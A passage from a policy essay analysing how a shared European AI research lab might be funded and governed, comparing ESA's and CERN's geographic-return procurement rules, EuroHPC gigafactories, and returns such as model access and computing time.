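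Leicht is blunter about the politics. The lab would have offices in several cities, partly to suit the staff and partly to avoid depending on one jurisdiction, which would also spread the tax revenue and the benefits to local technology companies. The list of countries hosting data centres would probably grow slightly for political reasons, because "some treasuries will want the investment to be local". Leicht sets aside another $80 billion, 16% of the total budget, for what the essay in effect calls a package of bribes, including payments to host regions and cheaper electricity for industry. This spending would be a visible line in the budget, whereas the cost of geographic return is hidden in contract prices. The lab could also still choose its own suppliers.

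Governments can also protect their interests through votes. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a board of national representatives whose votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested. They worry that countries with much influence over the funding of particular programmes might favour those that helped domestic industry. They therefore want the board to decide strategy and leave daily operations to the director, and cite the division of power between ESA's Council and its Director General as an instructive model.

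ESA's member governments stay out of much of its daily management, but they are more involved in contracts. The Council approves plans for large purchases and has even ordered work for particular countries. Governments can leave daily management alone partly because the return rule already protects their companies. If a shared AI lab copied this division of power without the rule, its members might try to use their votes to get work for their companies.

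### Knowledge and access

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, want a lab much closer to the original CERN. They list six reasons for CERN's success, including its treaty, its purely public funding and its concentration in one place. Member states benefit because their scientists work there for a while, then take what they learned back to universities and companies at home. The lab can therefore stay in one place without its host getting all the gains.

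This depends on people going home. A physicist who leaves CERN will often return to a university, since few companies compete to hire people for particle physics. AI researchers have better-paid options, and Juijn and colleagues note that more than 13% of those who attend graduate school in Europe leave for the United States. A small country might lose its best researchers first to the lab and then to American employers. CERN also uses its purchasing rules to benefit member countries. Some companies from countries with a poor industrial return can match the lowest bid if their own was close.

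Access to the models is easier to guarantee. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members votes and access to the most sensitive systems, while partial members would pay less and get only the less sensitive work. Leicht would let outside countries buy guaranteed access one level below the coalition's, without full voting rights. Access is an unusual return because one country can use the models without leaving much less for the others, at least while the lab has enough chips for everybody. When chips are short, the members would need to decide who goes first.

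Governments have already launched one shared lab, on a far smaller scale. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission for a non-profit lab that was to start in the first quarter of 2026. The centre recommended teams of mixed nationality. This could make it easier to move money and computing time to the most promising projects, because a government would presumably defend the budget of a team made up entirely of its own country's researchers.

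On 2 December 2026, seven countries, again including France and Germany, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. It is presumably the same plan with more members, since it is also a non-profit lab and has the same main backers. The initiative starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of computing a year on public machines, also for five years. That equals about 11,400 AI chips running day and night. It would be worth about $750 million over five years at the price Tan and colleagues assumed in 2025, roughly $1.50 an hour.

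This funding arrangement avoids much of the problem that geographic return is meant to solve. A government that contributes time on a computer in its own country keeps the building and the technicians' jobs, whatever the lab does with the results. The private partners supply much of the cash, so ministers don't have to justify sending that money abroad. The benefits the Élysée describes are for Europe as a whole: talent that stays, open science and new startups.

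The startups could still cause disputes between member countries. Under the original plan, as CFG describes it, the lab would hand over the companies it had nurtured once private investors could support them. Each company will need a headquarters in one country, and the other six will have helped to fund the company. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so its members have some time to agree on how to handle this.

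## What a return rule would do to an AI lab's spending

ESA spends most of its money on contracts with European companies, but an AI lab would have to spend much of its budget on chips that no European company makes. Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a CERN for AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years. The estimate is dated, but they published their assumptions, so readers can work out how a return rule would affect each kind of spending.

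| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13bn | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Interconnect (links between chips) | €5bn | a markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5bn | 470 megawatts at €14m per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5bn | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5bn | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
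| Operations | €1bn | maintenance and governance |

Two of these figures don't quite match the stated assumptions. The markups imply about €5.6 billion for interconnect, and the power use and price imply about €0.9 billion for energy. The differences nearly cancel, so the calculations below use the published figures.

A newer figure comes from the EU's call for AI gigafactories, which are large data centres for training and running advanced models. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), up to €10 billion of public money should attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total of about €30 billion would pay for up to seven data centres, but not for a research lab to use them. Leicht's $500 billion plan, also from 2026, would cost roughly ten times as much per year as the 2024 estimate.

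### The coefficients of a lab that imports its chips

Suppose that all the chips and interconnect come from outside the membership. This is realistic for the chips, though European firms could presumably supply some of the interconnect. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, warn that Europe's public AI data centres rely solely or mostly on Nvidia. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories.

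On this assumption, €18 billion of the €31.5 billion, or 57%, goes to foreign suppliers. ESA's formula excludes that money, so if the members' firms shared the other €13.5 billion in proportion to contributions, every state would still have a coefficient of 1. But a state that paid 20% of the budget, or €6.3 billion, would get only €2.7 billion of it back, so its minister could not promise that most of the money would return. At ESA, where about 90% of the budget goes to European companies, the same payment and coefficient would bring back about €5.7 billion.

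The €13.5 billion is also hard to share out. Buildings and energy take €8 billion of it, and both belong to particular places. Suppose the lab has two equal campuses in different countries, each of which pays 20% of the budget. If all the construction and energy at a campus counts as its host's work, and every euro has the same weight, each host's coefficient is

$$\frac{4/13.5}{0.20} \approx 1.48$$

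before it gets any of the money for staff or operations. The other members pay 60% of the budget. Even if all of that money went to them, they would have €5.5 billion of work and an average coefficient of 0.68. ESA's treaty doesn't allow a lower limit below 0.8.

Counting the researchers' salaries is a generous assumption, because if the researchers were the lab's own employees, their salaries would be excluded, as ESA's internal spending is. Only €9 billion would then count, each host's coefficient would be at least 2.22, and the other members' average would be at most 0.19.

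These results depend heavily on what counts as the host's work. If firms from the non-host members did half the construction, each host's coefficient would fall from 1.48 to 0.88, again before counting staff and operations. The lab could also use ESA's weighting for technological interest. Giving construction and energy a weight of 0.5 would cut the hosts' coefficients to 1.05 and let the other members' average reach 0.96, without reassigning any contracts. A lab that adopted the rule would therefore put much of its political effort into choosing builders and setting weights, which have little to do with the quality of its research.

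Raising the host's payment to match its share of the work, as in ESA's "fair contribution" idea, works less well when a lab imports so much. A host with 29.6% of the countable work would have to pay 29.6% of the whole budget, or €9.3 billion. That is €3 billion more than before, and over half of the increase would go to foreign chipmakers. Charging the host only for some of the building would be fairer.

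### CERN's softer rule

CERN's purchasing rules include a gentler way of helping countries that win little work. Like ESA, CERN calculates a return coefficient for each member state. The *Annual Procurement Report 2025* defines it over four calendar years and excludes utilities, purchases from non-member states and anything paid for with outside money. For supplies, a state is "well balanced" at 1.0 or above. Long-running services on CERN's site have a separate coefficient with a threshold of only 0.4, presumably because local firms have a large advantage.

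The main tool is a right to match the lowest price. CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) applies it to contracts above 100,000 Swiss francs. Suppose a French firm bids 10 million francs, a Polish firm 11.5 million, a Spanish firm 11.9 million and a Finnish firm 12.5 million, all for goods made at home. France was well balanced in the year from March 2025 and the other three were not. CERN would first ask the Polish firm to do the work for 10 million. If it refused, CERN would make the Spanish firm the same offer, and if that firm refused too, the French firm would win. The Finnish firm would get no offer because its bid was more than 20% above the lowest.

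CERN pays 10 million francs whoever wins, so this rule avoids the most obvious cost of geographic return. Other provisions are less strict about price. CERN can split a contract among several firms that have brought their prices close to the lowest bid, sometimes excluding the lowest bidder. According to CERN's *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*, since 2024 it has also been able to invite only firms offering goods and services from the 12 member states with the lowest returns, if there is enough competition among them.

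The right to match may also discourage firms from bidding, because preparing a good bid takes work and a firm in a well-balanced country can lose to a competitor that simply accepts its price. In *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, a set of slides for a meeting with national representatives, Lara (2023) acknowledged that CERN's rules might put companies off and so reduce competition. Bastianin and Del Bo (2019) describe the rules as aimed at securing a *juste retour*. They found that technological factors strongly affected which registered firms received orders for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, but that the political constraints also mattered.

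CERN's returns remain much less even than ESA's. In 2025 only 11 states were well balanced, though just two, Norway and Israel, had returns below 0.4. Germany and the UK were on the March 2025 list of poorly balanced states, but their governments keep paying. One reason may be that CERN's members contribute on a fixed scale, unlike the members of ESA's optional programmes. CERN's rule might be too weak to attract contributions to a shared AI lab that relied on voluntary funding.

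The matching rule would also do nothing for a lab's largest purchase, because no firm in a European member state could bid within 20% of Nvidia for equivalent chips. The rule could work for cooling systems, power equipment and construction. CERN's full tender procedure is also slow, taking nine months on average, compared with three for its simpler price enquiries. A lab that waited that long for chips could lose much of the advantage of having them.

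A lab that copied CERN would also need to define a product's origin carefully. CERN counts goods as coming from the country where they were made or underwent their "last major transformation". If a factory in one member state built €18 billion of imported chips and interconnect into finished servers, and the lab accepted this as a major transformation, the whole amount might count as that state's return. If the state's contribution were 20%, its coefficient would be about 2.9 from the servers alone, even if nearly all the money went on to foreign suppliers. ESA's auditors would be harder to satisfy because they look at where the value is added.

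### Which work can be divided

Building campuses in more countries would even out the coefficients but make it harder to train large models. In a typical training run, thousands of chips each process some of the data and then combine their results before starting the next step. If the links between campuses are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Juijn and colleagues would accept up to five campuses because 40,000 GB200 units at each would still be enough to train models matching those that leading companies were developing in 2024. Dividing the same units equally among the EU's 27 members would leave each with about 7,400.

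They give the example of ALT-EDIC, a project in which 16 EU countries aim to train models in their own languages. They consider its budget of under €100 million, shared among all the participants, far too small to produce competitive models. They also argue that large multilingual models have repeatedly outperformed smaller single-language models. If so, ten countries that each received a tenth of the training budget would each get much less than a tenth of the benefit of one good model.

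Research on distributed training has weakened the case for training a model at a single site. In January 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published Streaming DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for many steps and exchange their results a piece at a time. In experiments on models with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), it needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That May, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained further by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Both projects were far smaller than a frontier training run, so the cost of splitting such a run among several countries is still uncertain.

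*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) explains that pre-training usually needs a very large, well-connected cluster on one site. Reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model for users) may need just as much computing power, but a lab can spread them over several sites. Sieker adds that inference can become the largest cost once many people use a model. A lab might therefore begin with one or two campuses and add sites in other countries as its models came into use. This would spread the construction work, but most of the money for chips would still go abroad.

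Preparing data, testing models and building applications are easier still to divide, since they depend more on people than on fast links between chips. A team in Helsinki can check a model's Finnish without having the main cluster nearby. Engineers can also use machines in other countries. A member of OpenEuroLLM's project *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes working from Amsterdam on several European supercomputers. These tasks could give many members skilled work. But all the staff in the 2024 budget cost €4.5 billion, a quarter of what the chips and interconnect cost, so these tasks alone couldn't match large contributions.

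### How European programmes divide their resources

The EU has already spread smaller AI facilities widely. EuroHPC now oversees 19 AI Factories, which give companies and researchers computing time and support, and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Kyosovska and Renda studied the first 13 factories using data on patents, publications, investment, job vacancies and energy prices. They found that most were outside Europe's leading AI hubs and that their regions were not cooperating with each other. Only the factories in Sweden and Finland would have energy prices comparable to those in the US and China. These look like drawbacks of spreading facilities out, although a factory in a weaker region may help companies that would never move to Paris or Munich.

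The gigafactories concentrate resources more, with up to seven projects. Each smaller one can receive up to €500 million from the EU, and each larger one up to €1 billion. If four smaller and three larger ones were built, the EU would pay up to €5 billion and national governments would match it.

In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU said that each government commits to paying only for a site on its own territory. The government must at least match the EU's contribution, up to 17% of the eligible cost of the computing equipment. If that equipment cost €3 billion, the host government would pay at most €510 million. A government whose country isn't chosen pays nothing, though it can still buy computing time from the winners. This spares governments from paying for a data centre abroad, but it isn't geographic return, because nobody divides a common pot of contracts by nationality.

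The public money doesn't necessarily buy local work, however. When governments pay upfront, their contribution covers chips, memory, networking and software, while private investors pay for the building. Much of the public money will therefore go to foreign suppliers. In exchange for their contributions, the EU and the governments get a share of the computing capacity for five years. A government that joins is mainly buying computing time and a site at home.

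Even on these terms, some governments have needed more time to finish their budget procedures, so EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for smaller projects to 4 February 2027. The deadline for larger projects passed on 3 December 2026.

The Commission has backed a single team for model development. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June 2026 the prize went to EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Only EUROPA gets the resources, but its model will be open to everyone and cover all 24 official EU languages.

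SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, uses staged competitions, which lie between these approaches. It funds several teams at the start and drops some at each stage. A shared lab could start such a competition with teams in many countries, but a return rule would make it hard to drop teams later. Each time the lab dropped one, the return coefficient of that team's country would fall, and its government could demand other work just as the lab needed to concentrate its money on the best team.

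### Returns other than contracts

If a Portuguese firm wins a €10 million contract, a Danish firm can't win the same contract. But once a lab has trained a model, Portugal and Denmark can both use it.

Suppose ten states split the €31.5 billion equally. Their firms could get at most €13.5 billion of work between them, and less if salaries didn't count, so contracts could never give every state back more than it paid. Access to the models could. If it were worth €4 billion to each state (an invented figure), each would get more than the €3.15 billion it paid. But a mediocre model would be worth very little if members could buy a better one from an American company.

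The prospect of access can persuade a government to contribute money only if countries that don't contribute get less. EUROPA's model will be equally available to countries that contribute nothing, which is good for users but gives governments little reason to fund the next one. To attract money this way, a shared lab would have to reserve something for its members, such as earlier access or its most capable models. That would conflict with the open science that many supporters of a CERN for AI want.

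Security restricts access further. Juijn and colleagues would require governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before receiving the lab's most sensitive research. Two countries could pay the same amount and get different access because one had weaker security. Every extra place that stores a copy of a model gives thieves another target. Letting members use the model remotely would reduce that risk, but the lab would have to provide the computing power for all of them.

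A lab could also give member states shares of its computing time, which, unlike a model, gets used up. If it kept 70% of its 200,000 chip units for joint research and divided the rest in proportion to payments, a state that paid 20% would get 12,000 units and a state that paid 1% would get 600. Every state would get exactly its share, and the lab could still buy from any supplier. The joint project would be smaller, however, because the 60,000 units would no longer be available for the lab's own training runs.

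Computing time is also worth little to a country that can't use it. Sieker counted only one leading AI lab in Europe in 2025, France's Mistral, and doubted that the gigafactories could rely on such labs as customers. A country with few AI companies might struggle to use its chip-hours, much as a country without aerospace firms struggles with ESA contracts. But chip-hours are easier to pass on than contracts. A government could give them to universities or, if the lab allowed it, sell them to another member.

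Revenue and votes are as limited as contracts. A euro of licence income can go to only one treasury, and a larger share of the votes for Germany means a smaller share for everybody else. Licences to use the model are less limited because many companies can hold one, but each company gains less of an advantage when its competitors have one too. None of these returns would tie the lab to particular suppliers.

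Staff exchange mixes the two kinds of return, because it provides both a limited number of jobs and knowledge that can be shared. Under a strict quota, a state that paid 1% would be entitled to 30 of the lab's 3,000 jobs, and the lab could have to turn down better candidates to fill them. Short placements would reduce these problems, because several people could use the same place in turn and share what they learned when they returned home.

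Hosting a site is the hardest return to divide, but the lab could compensate the other members with computing time. A host might receive fewer chip-hours than its payment would otherwise earn, and a country without a site might receive more. Governments would have to agree on how many chip-hours hosting a data centre was worth, but they could do that once, before construction began, and leave the lab free to choose its suppliers.
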